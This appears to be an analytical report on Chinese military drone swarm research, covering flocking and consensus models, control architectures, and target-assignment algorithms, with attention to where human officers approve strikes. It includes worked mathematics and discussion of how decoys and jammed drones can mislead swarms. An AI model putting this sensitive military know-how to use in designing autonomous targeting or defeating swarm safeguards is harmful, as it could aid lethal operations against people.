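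Some PLA units had handled such equipment by then. Army Recognition's *Chinese army tests drone swarm and armored vehicle integration* describes an undisclosed unit training in May 2020 with a system that links a drone swarm to armoured vehicles. The unit was trying out the system, which does not show that the PLA had adopted it. The account of the unit's success came from the system's maker, a subsidiary of another state company, China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation.

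In April 2025 Chen and Stewart found that no Chinese swarm prototype was publicly known to be fully operational in regular combat units. The 2026 demonstrations do not overturn this finding. NUDT, a university, ran the one-soldier test broadcast in January, and an engineer explained Atlas on a test range in March. Army Recognition treated the March demonstration as a sign that algorithm-driven warfare was becoming operational, but it described a complete attack sequence on a range, not a unit receiving the system. In September 2026 the Foreign Policy Research Institute still treated the 96-drone figure as a company claim, though a fairly credible one.

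After ten years of public flights, the known operators are still mostly engineers and researchers. A brigade could have Swarm II vehicles without foreign analysts knowing, since the PLA does not have to announce what it fields. The demonstrations show how CETC's software can divide the work with a person, but the broadcasts do not cover what a PLA commander would allow the software to do in a war.

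## Swarm intelligence modelled on animals, and the military chain of command

Chinese researchers often use birds, fish and bees to explain how drones can fly together without a pilot for each one. Each starling in a flock reacts only to its neighbours, yet the whole flock turns together without a leader. This is an example of emergence, in which a group behaves in an ordered way because each member follows simple rules, without a central plan. *Recent development of unmanned aerial vehicle swarms* (Jia, Tian and Li, 2020) traces the idea of swarm combat directly to emergence.

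Luo Hailong, Wu Jian and Wang Xin, of the PLA's Unit 66133, write in *Some Thoughts on Drone Swarm Operations* (2019) that individual drones have no intelligence and that the group shows some only because its members interact. They see practical advantages in this: simple drones are quick to build, the enemy has no central node to destroy, and a larger swarm needs relatively little extra radio traffic.

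An army works the other way round. Orders go down a chain of command, and an officer answers for what happens.

### Three rules and no target

Much of the engineering goes back to computer animation. In *Flocks, Herds and Schools* (1987), Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock by giving each of them three rules:

- Keep apart: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Align: match the speed and direction of the neighbours.
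- Stay together: steer towards the middle of the nearby group.

A drone can do the same. Many times a second, it takes the positions and velocities of its neighbours, works out a correction for each rule and adds them up. In a common version, the drone's acceleration is

a = w₁ × separation + w₂ × alignment + w₃ × cohesion

where the engineer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. If the last weight is too high, the drones crowd together, and if it is too low, the flock drifts apart.

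None of these rules determines where the flock goes, so Reynolds had to add a "migratory urge", a direction or a point supplied by the animator. In a military swarm, a search area or a target would serve the same purpose, and it has to come from outside the flocking rules.

Tamás Vicsek and colleagues showed in 1995 how a flock can agree on a direction that nobody chose. In their model, every particle moves at the same speed v and repeatedly adopts the average direction of the particles around it, plus a random error. They measured the order among N particles as

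φ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N × v)

which is 1 when all of them move the same way and close to 0 when they move at random. Once the random error fell below a threshold, the particles began to line up. Physicists call such a change a phase transition, as when water freezes. Nothing in the model determines the common direction, which can differ from one run to the next.

### From bird flocks to control software

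He Ming, of the PLA's Army Engineering University, has led much of the recent Chinese work on applying this to drones. *Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides research on flocks into three levels and matches each with a way of controlling drones.

Layered control copies the pattern of who follows whom in a flock. Homing pigeons have ranks, with some birds regularly leading others. One study that He and colleagues cite found that pigeons average their neighbours' directions on a smooth path but follow leaders in sudden turns. Interaction control concerns which neighbours a drone reacts to. Starlings respond to a roughly fixed number of nearby birds, about six or seven, regardless of distance, which helps the flock hold together when it spreads out. Behaviour control copies whole manoeuvres, such as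 the sharp collective turns of starlings or the close formations of geese.

He and colleagues then propose a fourth technique, "phase transition control". A cruising swarm may suddenly have to change formation or scatter. They treat this as a change in the state of the whole group, like the one in Vicsek's model. They want to use the software to trigger it, so that the engineer controls when the group changes its behaviour without directing each drone.

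Later papers describe ways this could work. *Phase Transition Control of UAV Swarm Based on Bird-inspired Self-propelled Mechanism* (Duan, You and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to each drone's equations that imitates the pull of a nest on birds. The paper proves that its model swarm has two stable patterns of motion and that the term can switch the swarm between them in either direction.

He's own group applied the idea to avoiding obstacles in *A Phase-Transition Obstacle Avoidance Method for UAV Swarms* (2026), written with officers from two numbered PLA units. Each drone estimates the danger around it, and the drones agree on a shared risk value. The software uses that value to reshape an imaginary landscape in which obstacles are hills and the desired positions are valleys. Every drone then moves downhill, with some damping to prevent overshoot. Compared with software that switches abruptly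 at a threshold, the method reduced the rate of change in the control commands by about 26 percent and their peak by about 18 percent.

Both results come from simulations, and both concern movement. The 2024 review's table of American projects includes an attack, a US Navy exercise in which a "Super Swarm" destroyed a surface vessel, but the entry does not identify who chose the vessel. The entry on CODE describes a test in January 2022 in which one real MQ-20 drone and five simulated aircraft searched an area together. When a virtual enemy entered the area, the group handled target assignment, deciding which drone should leave the formation and fight. The enemy became a target by entering the area, presumably under a rule somebody had written beforehand.

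*A Phase Transition Control Method for UAV Swarm Based on Birds' Behaviors* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is about how a swarm should change shape when it has several tasks. It too starts from tasks that already exist.

### Geese, bees and wolves

PLA writers on tactics draw on the same animals more loosely. In 2018 Li Jiafu divided drone warfare into four forms and called autonomous swarm operations the main mode of the future. "Autonomous" could mean that the swarm only flies and divides up its work without help, or that it also decides what to attack.

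Zhang Yuantao and co-authors distinguished three types of swarm in 2019: the goose flock, the bee swarm and the mothership. The bee swarm strikes targets that the mission's planners chose beforehand, so it has less discretion than a swarm ordered to attack any radar in an area.

The other two names describe how drones travel more than how they attack. Geese fly in formation behind a leader. If the drones do the same, assigning a target to the leader would assign it to the whole flock. A mothership carries smaller drones and releases them near the fight. Its crew or a distant headquarters could assign targets at release, but the drones could also search for their own.

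Zhang Yan and Wang Le model the drone swarm on a wolf pack in *When Drones Have Swarm Intelligence* (2021), written for the military's press. They describe a lead wolf that tracks the prey and gives orders while the others divide up the hunt. In their swarm, a lead drone with better sensors identifies and follows the target, and the other drones follow its track. The swarm therefore relies on one drone to identify the target, and they do not explain who tells that drone what counts as a target.

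They are more careful than most about what counts as a swarm. They call the American simulation of eight drones attacking an Aegis destroyer a "pseudo-swarm" because the drones shared no information, though other Chinese authors had used it as proof of what swarms can do. But they count the 13 drones that attacked the Russian base in Syria as a centrally controlled swarm, although those drones followed fixed coordinates.

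Luo, Wu and Wang shift from one meaning of autonomy to another in their article. In their passage on swarm intelligence, the swarm fights autonomously "according to pre-programmed requirements". In the next passage, on saturation attacks, it selects its targets precisely and assigns the attacks itself. The two statements are compatible if the program lists types of target and the software finds individual targets of each type. But the officers do not say this, and a reader could quote either passage as the PLA's view of the human role.

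### Why a flock is hard to command

The objection to putting a flock under military command starts with the difficulty of predicting its behaviour. An engineer can know every rule in the software and still not know what 200 drones will do, because each drone reacts to the others and a small early difference can change the whole group's course. Zhao and colleagues list emergence among the features of unmanned swarms and complain that tests of these swarms have unclear indicators and vague standards. He Ming also co-wrote a 2018 paper on recognising and suppressing emergent behaviour in drone swarms, so at least one leading researcher regards some emergence as a fault to correct.

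This premise is true only up to a point. Duan and colleagues could prove which patterns their swarm would settle into, and a commander could rely on such a proof as long as the real drones behaved like the model. They are much less likely to do so if an enemy jams or deceives them. Machine learning may also make prediction harder, because nobody would have written all the rules that the drones follow. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* (2026) proposes future work that combines phase transition control with deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial, error and reward.

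The next premise is that a commander answers for the result, which does not require perfect foresight. An artillery officer cannot say where each shell will land but knows roughly how widely the shells scatter, and can use that to decide whether to fire near a village. The equivalent for a swarm would be how often it attacks the wrong target in realistic tests. An officer would struggle to get that figure under standards as vague as those Zhao and colleagues describe.

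The last premise is that the PLA values central control. It is the Communist Party's army, its political officers share authority with commanders, and Party committees decide major questions. The command ship that Yue Lijun and co-authors proposed for naval warfare fits that tradition. But Zhang Yan and Wang Le criticise centrally controlled swarms because cutting the link to the ground disables all the drones at once. They see swarms without a central controller as the main direction of development.

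Swarm self-organisation therefore conflicts with central command, but less than it seems to. The Party can insist on deciding whether to attack, and with what aim, while leaving individual drones' movements to the swarm. The conflict arises when an order such as "destroy the air defences" has to become a decision to hit one particular vehicle. Neither central control of the aim nor the flocking rules determine who makes that decision.

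### Limits, layers and orders a machine can read

One approach in Chinese military writing is to let the drones organise themselves as they like, provided they stay inside a set area, keep to their mission and attack only what the rules allow. This is probably the easiest approach to build, since software can reliably check a position or the time. It is much less reliable at checking whether an object belongs to a permitted class.

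Another approach is to keep a hierarchy above the swarm. *Research review of UAV swarm mission planning method* (Jia and Wang, 2021) distinguishes top-down planning, which uses logic and rules to match drones with tasks, from bottom-up planning, in which the match emerges from the drones' interaction. An army could use top-down planning for the parts of a plan that officers care about and bottom-up planning for the rest. Both methods start with a list of tasks, so whoever writes the list still has considerable power over the targets.

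PLA writers have reasons to want people in command of swarms. Some warn that commanding many unmanned systems may cause chaos. According to the US Army War College's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, PLA theorists who hope to win with masses of cheap drones still consider people critical for strategic judgment, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments. People can plan before launch, but to respond to sudden developments during flight they need a working link to the swarm and enough time.

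A more radical proposal is to rewrite command documents in machine-readable form. An officer who receives a written order is expected to fill in its gaps. For example, "Suppress the enemy radars before the landing" does not specify what to do about a radar beside a hospital, or one that has stopped transmitting, but a competent officer will know or ask. A drone needs coordinates for the area, start and end times, target classes that its software can recognise, and explicit conditions for breaking off.

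Such an order would make responsibility clearer, because investigators could compare what the commander permitted with what the swarm did. It would also mean that people exercise much of their judgment when writing the order. In a machine-readable order, "radar" means whatever the recognition software accepts as a radar, which may not be what the commander meant.

### Half the flock follows a decoy

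Suppose an officer sends 40 drones to attack radars within a designated area. The enemy switches on a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar. The drones closest to it turn towards it, their neighbours match their heading, and soon 20 are flying to the decoy while the other 20 continue towards a real radar.

Pigeon flocks split when predators attack, and engineers want drone swarms to split and rejoin when they have several jobs to do. *A review on fission-fusion behavior in unmanned aerial vehicle swarm systems* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making this happen. A swarm can split because its members follow different leaders, have different tasks, or react to an outside stimulus. Most of the methods suit small swarms with an advanced control centre. The method based on outside stimuli works for swarms of any size, but it requires drones that perceive their surroundings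 well and recognise what they perceive, a requirement that decoys exploit.

Vicsek's φ, which measures order in a flock, would barely reflect the mistake. If the two halves fly in directions 60 degrees apart, φ is still about 0.87 for the whole flock and 1 within each half. Every drone is keeping its distance, matching its neighbours and staying with its group.

The limits do not help either if the decoy is inside the box and transmits during the permitted hours. A machine-readable order could require a camera to confirm every radar signal before an attack. That would protect against a bare transmitter, but perhaps not against one mounted on a mock-up truck, and whoever writes the order would have to think of decoys in advance.

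An officer watching from above could recall the half of the swarm heading for the decoy. At 100 km/h, drones five kilometres from the decoy would reach it in three minutes, so the officer would have enough time if the link works and they can tell which half is wrong. The wolf-pack model makes this easier because there are fewer leaders to watch, but if a leader heads for the decoy, its followers go too.

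Zhang Yuantao's bee swarm would ignore the decoy transmitter if its preset targets were coordinates, but it would also miss a real radar that had driven away an hour earlier. A swarm that finds its own targets can locate a radar that has moved, but it can also mistake a decoy for a real one.

The enemy could also split a swarm on purpose. Ding and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on countering large swarm attacks this way. Wu Minwen fears that opponents would decipher a swarm's algorithms, and an enemy who knew what made the drones turn could build a better decoy. Ditter reports that Wu's remedies include encrypting each subgroup of a large swarm separately. That would limit the damage from a broken code, but an enemy could still use a decoy without breaking the encryption.

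CETC's Atlas demonstration in March 2026, which used three similar-looking targets, was a mild version of this problem. Accounts differ on when the system identified the command vehicle. CCTV+ reports that it did so before opening the launcher, so a person could have checked the choice before launch. EurAsian Times reports that it did so after launch, when any check would have depended on the link.

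## Central, distributed and leader-follower control

A swarm's designers decide which members hold information and which make decisions, and this determines where an officer sends an order. If half the swarm is heading for a decoy, for example, the officer might send the recall to a computer that steers all the drones (central control), to one lead drone (leader-follower control), or to any drone in range that will pass it on (distributed control).

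Chinese engineers often classify swarms as centralised, distributed or mixed. Dong Zhaorong, Zhao Min and colleagues (2024), in *Review on Key Technologies of Autonomous Collaboration in Heterogeneous Unmanned System Cluster*, use these labels for the communication network, meaning which machines exchange data with each other. The labels don't specify who gives the orders, because drones can pass messages directly to each other and still all obey one commander.

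### Who knows and who decides

Under centralised control, every drone sends its data to one place, such as a ground station or a lead aircraft, which assigns each drone its task. A person there could see everything the swarm finds and change any drone's target, so this architecture makes it easiest for a human to approve each attack. But a computer can also do this job, in which case centralised control involves no more human judgment than any other kind.

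Under central control, all radio traffic runs through the centre. If 100 drones each send video at 2 megabits a second, the centre has to receive 200 megabits a second. If each drone sends only its position and status, in 100-byte messages ten times a second, the total is 0.8 megabits a second. A centre that directs the drones' movements is therefore much easier to build than one where a person looks at every target.

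The centre also needs links that reach the whole swarm. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found a 100-kilometre data link among the products of China's civilian drone industry and considers that range atypical for civilian use. A longer link does not remove the main weakness of central control. Dong Zhaorong and colleagues point out that the entire data network fails if the enemy destroys the central node.

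In a distributed swarm, each drone chooses its own actions using data from its sensors and its neighbours. A drone that receives data from six neighbours has about the same amount to receive in a swarm of 50 as in a swarm of 500. If every drone needs data from every other, the load grows quickly, and 100 drones must handle 9,900 one-way exchanges. Dong Zhaorong and colleagues warn that distributed networks process information less efficiently as they grow, because each machine must store and process the data the others send.

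The enemy cannot disable a distributed swarm by shooting down one drone, but false information can spread between neighbouring drones. A human order can spread the same way, starting from any drone in range. The officer may not know how many drones the order has reached, which matters a great deal if the order is to stop.

In leader-follower control, one drone holds the plan and often carries the best sensors. The others keep their places relative to it and need little more than its position and speed, so a low-bandwidth link is enough. The human operator sends orders to the leader. Dong Zhaorong and colleagues cite Russia's P-800 anti-ship missiles, which can fly as a group with one designated as leader. The leader climbs to search for targets, although it is the same kind of missile as the rest.

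Some followers cannot check the guidance they receive from their leader. Dong Zhaorong and colleagues describe a low-cost scheme from 2022 in which the attacking aircraft carry no seekers and rely on a scouting aircraft for guidance all the way to the target. They object that the scheme's designers did not consider how close the two types of aircraft must stay to communicate during the final approach.

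Mixed designs combine these arrangements in layers. In one common form, each drone leads a group of ground vehicles that communicate only with it, and the drones exchange data with each other as equals. A swarm of 100 could have ten groups, with each leader communicating with nine followers and nine other leaders. An officer would then send orders to the ten leaders, or to one leader that relays them to the rest. Losing a leader would cut off its nine followers unless another machine took over.

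### Scharre's four models

The American defence analyst Paul Scharre described four models of swarm decision-making in an article for War on the Rocks, which CNAS (2015), a Washington research organisation, also promoted. Chen and Stewart applied these models to China in their 2025 study, which is their own comparison, not the PLA's.

| Model | Who holds the information and decides | Radio traffic | Weak point | Where a human order enters |
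|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One planner collects everything and tasks each drone | Heavy at the centre | The planner and its links | At the planner |
| Hierarchical | Squad leaders control drones, and higher controllers direct the leaders | Moderate, divided among the leaders | Each leader, for its own squad | At the top, or at one squad's leader |
| By consensus | The drones share information and settle on an answer by voting or bidding | Repeated exchanges until they agree | False values, and delay when links are poor | In the question put to the drones, or through one member |
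| Emergent | Each drone reacts to those around it | Light, or none if it can see its neighbours | Group behaviour that is hard to predict | In the rules before launch, or through a few members in flight |

The Chinese designs cover the whole range of control models. Yue Lijun and co-authors describe a centralised system in which a command ship processes everything its unmanned systems find. Zhang Yan and Wang Le's wolf-pack design is hierarchical. He Ming's group combined two models for obstacle avoidance, with the drones agreeing on a shared risk value by consensus and each then finding its own way. These are proposals and simulations, so they are poor evidence of how common each model is in equipment the PLA might use.

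The swarms that have flown are harder to classify. CETC's 2016 swarm had a network without a central node, but that describes only how messages travelled, not how the drones were controlled. In the Swarm II video, the drones could have negotiated their search routes among themselves, or a computer in the vehicle could have planned all the routes before take-off.

In September 2026, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute described decentralised networking as mature for swarms of identical drones, which it said can recover from losses and jamming by themselves (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). It was less confident about swarms that mix different types of machine, and it complained of duplicated projects and incompatible systems. This incompatibility hinders hierarchical control, because a squad leader made by one company cannot direct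 another company's drones without a common interface.

The institute also claims that its swarms can autonomously screen targets and see through camouflage. Liang does not report who then decides whether to attack.

Like Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, Scharre expected human control to shift from individual drones to the swarm as a whole. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* finds a similar shift towards less centralised and less direct command in military thinking about robotic swarms generally. Less centralised control does not have to take target selection away from people, since an officer can give a distributed swarm a list of approved targets. Central control also does not guarantee that people choose the targets, because a central computer can select them itself.

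### How drones agree on a heading

Consensus needs a rule that brings the drones' values together. The basic one tells each drone to compare its own value with its neighbours' values and move part of the way towards them. Dong Zhaorong and colleagues describe consensus theory, together with a real or imaginary leader, as the mainstream approach to controlling formations of drones and ground vehicles. In symbols, drone i updates its value x as follows:

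xᵢ(next) = xᵢ + ε × Σ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

The sum runs over the drone's neighbours j. The weight aᵢⱼ is how strongly neighbour j influences drone i, and is zero if there is no link between them. The step size ε determines how far the drone moves in each round.

In a simple example, three drones start with headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees, and each is linked to the other two with a weight of 1. The step size is 0.2. In the first round, the drone at 0 adds its differences from the other two headings, 30 and 90, to get 120, then turns by 0.2 times that, to 24 degrees. The other two drones do the same calculation at the same time. The right-hand column shows what happens if the third drone is a leader that ignores the others and stays at 90.

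| Round | No leader | Third drone leads at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 30, 90 | 0, 30, 90 |
| 1 | 24, 36, 60 | 24, 36, 90 |
| 2 | 33.6, 38.4, 48 | 39.6, 44.4, 90 |
| 3 | 37.4, 39.4, 43.2 | 50.6, 52.6, 90 |
| Eventually | 40, 40, 40 | 90, 90, 90 |

Without a leader, the drones settle at a heading of 40, the average of their starting headings. Each link works equally in both directions, so it turns the two drones it connects by equal and opposite amounts, and the total of the headings stays at 120. With a leader, whose heading is fixed, the two followers stop turning only when they match that heading, whatever the starting average was.

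Agreement with the leader takes longer. The leaderless group is within one degree of its final heading after five rounds, while the followers need 20 to get that close to 90. A larger step would speed this up, but only to a point. Above two-thirds, the three leaderless drones would overshoot by more each time and never agree. (Real flight software also has to allow for the fact that headings run in a circle. The plain average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, which would turn two drones flying roughly north towards the south.)

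### Steering the swarm through one member

A person can therefore steer the whole group through one drone. The followers do not need to know which drone is the leader, or that there is one. The method works with 300 drones as well as with three, as long as the leader's heading can reach every drone, directly or through other drones. This is one way a single operator could truthfully claim to control a very large swarm with one radio link.

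The operator controls the value that the drones share. If that value is a heading or a position, the operator decides where the swarm goes but may have no say in what it attacks there. Drones can also use the rule to agree on what they have found. Suppose three drones look at a truck and estimate the probability that it carries a radar at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. By equal consensus they settle on 0.4, and a swarm ordered to attack anything above 0.5 would leave the truck alone. If the first drone is the leader, they all settle on 0.9 and the swarm attacks. The officer who set the threshold would have influenced both results without judging this particular truck.

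An enemy can exploit the same mathematics. Suppose jamming or a fault leaves the first of the three drones stuck at 0 degrees while the leader stays at 90. The remaining drone settles at 45, a heading nobody chose. Adding drones does not prevent this. In a swarm of 100 with equal links between all the drones, the other 98 would also settle at 45. Without a proper leader, the stuck drone would bring the other 99 to its own heading.

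An engineer could program each drone to ignore the most extreme values it receives. But when a leader begins a sharp turn, its heading is the most extreme, so the drones might also ignore a turn the commander ordered. Digital signatures would let the drones recognise the real leader and reject an impostor, but they would not help if the real leader had followed a decoy.

Another option is a virtual leader, an imaginary aircraft whose path each drone's software calculates. The enemy cannot shoot it down. The operator can change its path in flight, but any drone that misses the message will follow the old one. If nobody can reach the drones, the swarm will follow the path the officer chose before launch.

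### Moving control when drones are lost

Chinese researchers have recently tried to keep the advantages of central control without depending on one machine. In *Software-defined resilient networking architecture for UAV swarms* (2026), published in NUDT's journal, Gan, Dong and colleagues at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics propose combining centralised and distributed control. If the node that holds authority failed, authority would move to another node.

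They simulated two ways of repairing the network. In the first, neighbours of a lost drone fill the gap themselves. In the second, replacements come from a pool of resources, which presumably requires a controller with a wider view. When the swarm lost only a few drones, repair by neighbours cut the average delay by 38.5 percent compared with the pool. As losses grew, a combination of central and distributed controllers was fastest. Under constant electronic interference, this combination cut the delay by 18.3 percent compared with purely distributed control.

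In a simulation, local decisions worked well for small repairs, and some central coordination was useful when the damage was widespread. This is some evidence that jamming does not always favour complete decentralisation, though it concerns only how fast the network recovers.

In this paper, "control authority" means authority over the network. The design is "intent-driven", a network engineering term for systems in which someone states the result they want, such as a reliable connection between two groups, and software works out the settings. PLA writers on command use "intent" differently, to mean what a commander wants from an operation. The paper's abstract describes no role for a human operator and does not mention permission to attack.

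The distinction would matter a lot if the PLA used such a scheme in an armed swarm. A drone that takes over message routing does not also need the authority to approve strikes. Designers could let the routing role pass automatically to another drone and make strike authority expire when the link to the officer fails. If they put both in the same software role, the loss of one drone could pass the decision to attack to another that no officer had chosen for that task.

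*Architecture and key technologies of intelligent cooperative IOODA technology system* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole cycle of a swarm operation. IOODA extends OODA, the sequence "observe, orient, decide, act" that the US Air Force officer John Boyd used to describe combat. The lead author, Dong Xiwang, specializes in formation control at Beihang University in Beijing, and the article appeared in a 2025 issue of China's main aeronautics journal. It cites work on communication networks, sensor fusion, threat assessment, task allocation, formation control and missile guidance, including the founding papers on consensus from 2004 and 2005 and studies of how to keep a group in agreement during cyberattacks.

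Dong Xiwang and colleagues cite a paper on threat assessment for an underwater vehicle with a human in the loop, and another on an artificial military staff that helps a commander decide. They also cite software that allocates targets or learns to fight by reinforcement learning. These citations show that engineers have automated methods for most stages of the cycle, but not where the architecture itself puts a person. Such a cycle could pause at "decide" for an officer's approval or continue without it.

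### What patents can show

Researchers also use patents to follow Chinese swarm technology. Stewart surveyed these patents in 2023, before the joint study with Chen. DroneXL (2026) cites a newer count from the Wall Street Journal, in which Chinese military researchers have made more than 930 patent filings related to swarm intelligence since 2022, against about 60 by American engineers. The Journal's article is about Chinese work on swarms modelled on animals, and CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, dates it to 24 January.

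The ratio of more than 15 to one overstates what patents can show about military strength, because a filing does not mean a working weapon exists and either country may keep its most sensitive inventions secret. The category is also loose, since "swarm intelligence" refers to a family of optimisation algorithms that can run on a single computer. Dong Zhaorong and colleagues mention these algorithms as a way to choose the mix of aircraft before a mission. A patent on one need not involve drones that communicate with each other.

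In a July 2025 study of Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024, Ditter judged that China had largely lagged behind the leading military powers in research on autonomous and semi-autonomous swarms. China could have lagged and still produced a large number of filings, particularly if many of them cover small variations on the same control methods. The period Ditter studied also ended before the Atlas demonstration.

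Even an exact count would be weak evidence about the human role. A patent on swarm control protects a technical method, and applicants have little reason to describe the officer who approves the attack. If a filing describes a drone that "receives a target", the target could have come from a person, a lead drone or a computer on the ground.

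## Sharing out tasks and targets within the swarm

Chinese engineers have published a great deal on target assignment, which they also call task allocation. The software usually starts with a finished list of targets, so somebody has to choose the targets before it runs.

News reports rarely separate assigning tasks among the drones from choosing targets. According to OODA Loop, state television said in the January 2026 broadcast about one soldier and 200 drones that the drones could "divide tasks via autonomous algorithms" while scouting and striking several targets. That claim is only about how tasks are assigned, so a person could have chosen all of the targets in the test or none of them.

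### Three drones, a radar and a truck

Operations researchers have studied target assignment since the 1950s, long before anyone had a drone swarm. In the textbook version, target j has a value Vⱼ, and drone i has a chance pᵢⱼ of destroying it. The aim is to leave as little value standing as possible:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if drone i attacks target j and 0 otherwise, and each drone can attack only once. The product is the chance that a target survives because every drone sent against it misses.

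Suppose an officer has three drones and lists two targets, a radar worth 10 and a truck worth 6. Each drone has a 50% chance of destroying whichever target it attacks.

| Drones on radar | Drones on truck | Radar value left | Truck value left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 6 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.75 | 10.75 |

The best plan sends two drones to the radar and one to the truck. If the officer swaps the values, two drones go to the truck instead. In both cases, the officer shapes the attack without approving any individual strike.

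The values assigned to targets affect the result less than the choice of which targets to list, though. With the radar valued at 10, the allocation of drones stays the same for any truck value between 2.5 and 10. Below 2.5, all three drones go to the radar and the truck escapes. Raising the truck's value from 6 to 7 therefore does not change the allocation, while adding the truck to the list exposes it to attack.

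Whoever estimates the enemy's defences also influences how the drones are assigned. If an anti-aircraft gun arrives next to the radar and cuts the hit chance there to 0.1, the best plan is to send one drone to the radar and two to the truck, even though nobody has changed the target list or the values. The formula counts only what the enemy has left, so it does not account for a bus parked beside the radar unless a planner adds a rule, such as a ban on attacks near a road.

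In many papers, the targets' values are given in the set-up. *Task planning method for coordinated attacks on ground targets under time constraints* (Chen Zihao, Li Juan and colleagues, 2023) has five cases with three ground targets each. In one case, every target is worth 90. In another, with the same positions and defences, the targets are worth 90, 70 and 50. By the textbook formula with a hit chance of one half, two of six drones would go to each target in both cases. The values matter most when drones are scarce. With only four drones, each target would get one, and the fourth drone could go to any target if the values were equal but would go to the target worth 90 if they were not.

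Other engineers do not consider a target's value when assigning aircraft. In *考虑避碰与任务分配的多飞行器协同制导技术*, a paper on guiding several aircraft together, Zheng Duo, Han Yu and colleagues (2023) match aircraft to moving targets so that the total flight path is short and the aircraft do not hit each other. With this method, a person could influence the choice of targets only through the list of targets.

### Searching, bidding and grouping

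A computer can try every plan for three drones, but 20 drones and five targets allow about 95 trillion plans, so most of the Chinese literature is about finding a good plan quickly. In *Review on UAV swarm task allocation technology*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the methods by whether one computer solves the problem or the drones solve it among themselves.

In central optimisation, one computer searches for the best possible plan, often by ruling out whole groups of bad plans without checking each one. Bi and colleagues object that this puts a heavy load on the control centre and copes badly with random events and changing conditions.

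Swarm-inspired search looks for a good plan, not necessarily the best one. In particle swarm optimisation, the software starts with many random plans, scores them, and repeatedly moves each one closer to the best found so far. The "swarm" is the set of candidate plans, not the drones. *UAV task allocation method based on hybrid bald eagle-aquila optimization* (Wu Chaofan, Huang He and colleagues, 2026) combines search methods named after two birds of prey. The software took terrain and threats into account and outperformed five other methods in tests. The combined method affects only how the software searches for a plan, not how the drones fly.

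Market methods let the drones divide the tasks among themselves. In a contract net, one drone announces a task, the others reply with how well they could do it, and the announcer picks a winner. In an auction, the drones bid for targets. The first drone would remove 5 points of expected value by attacking the radar or 3 by attacking the truck, so it takes the radar. The second would remove only another 2.5 from the radar but 3 from the truck, so it takes the truck. The third would remove 2.5 from the radar or 1.5 from the truck, so it joins the attack on the radar. The drones reach the best plan in the table without a central computer, though somebody still has to give them the values they use to bid.

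In *Research review of task allocation for unmanned swarm based on market mechanism*, a 2023 review from the PLA's Army Engineering University, Zhai, He and colleagues favour market-based methods because they need little computation and place few limits on the size or shape of the network. Bi and colleagues warn that these methods need good communications. Both can be right, because an auction can run on many kinds of network, but if bids get lost, two drones may each act as the winner of the same target.

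One way to reduce that risk is to combine an auction with the consensus methods used for formation flight. In *Target Assignment in the Multi-UAV Combat Based on Distributed Compensation Auction Algorithm*, Chen Yiyang, Hua Yongzhao and colleagues (2024) have each drone estimate the state of all the others before it bids. Before the auction, they model the "benefit matrix", a table of what each drone would gain by attacking each target.

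Clustering divides the problem so that each group of drones can solve a smaller one. The common K-means method starts with several centres, attaches each object to the nearest one, moves every centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Bi and colleagues also describe self-organising methods, in which a drone takes up a task when a local signal passes a threshold. These methods need little computation and still work when the swarm grows or loses members, but an officer would probably find it harder to predict which drone will attack which target. Some newer papers describe assignment software trained by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* applies this approach to interceptors.

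An officer could give the same approved target list to software that uses any of these types of method, so we can infer little from the method about who selected the targets.

### Sixty drones for three targets

Wang Jingyu, Jiang Ping and colleagues (2025), a team led from NUDT, worked through a much larger case in *基于任务可靠性的无人集群作战试验方案设计*, a paper on planning combat trials of drone swarms. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the team wanted to predict before take-off how reliably a plan would succeed.

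The simulated battlefield measures 16 by 20 kilometres and contains a command post, a base, a warehouse, jammers, anti-aircraft guns and a shoulder-fired missile. The planners know the number, type and rough positions of the targets from earlier intelligence. They have 21 scout drones and 39 one-way attack drones, and use a form of particle swarm optimisation to look for a plan that is reliable and cheap.

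Like the textbook formula, the model multiplies the chances that each drone fails against a target. It then multiplies the three targets' chances of destruction, because the mission succeeds only if the swarm destroys all three. The model therefore doesn't need target values, and a warehouse counts for as much as a command post. Under this rule, sending two drones to the radar and one to the truck would be no better than the reverse, since either plan has a 37.5 percent chance of destroying both.

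The winning plan sends 17 attack drones to the command post, 7 to the base and 15 to the warehouse, with an estimated reliability of about 0.99. The runner-up matches those numbers but uses a different mix of the two drone models. Wang and colleagues chose between the plans by running each 100 times with varying distances to the targets. Both plans cost 21.7 million yuan, the price of all 60 drones, so trying to minimize cost did not reduce the number of drones used.

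The scouting half of the plan is odder, because it sends all 21 scouts to the area around one anti-aircraft gun and none to the strips of the battlefield that contain the three targets. This is probably because the model counts a strip without scouts as a complete success. An attack that followed this plan would in effect rely on what intelligence officers knew before launch.

The whole target list therefore comes from people, or at least from intelligence reports, and the swarm cannot add to it. Before take-off, the computer sets how many drones will attack each target. The drones do not exchange data in the model, because Wang and colleagues leave communication between drones to later work.

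The model has no approval step either. The attack drones leave only after the scouts have sent back their findings, so an officer could review these before releasing the attack, but the model multiplies the reliability of the scouting directly by that of the strike. Approval after launch would be much harder, because the attack drones fly at 400 km/h and the farthest target is at most 3.5 kilometres away, a flight of about half a minute. Wang and colleagues describe their comparison of the plans as a reference for commanders, so a person would presumably choose the plan. The equations would not show an approval given before launch, so its absence from them is only weak evidence that NUDT would do without one.

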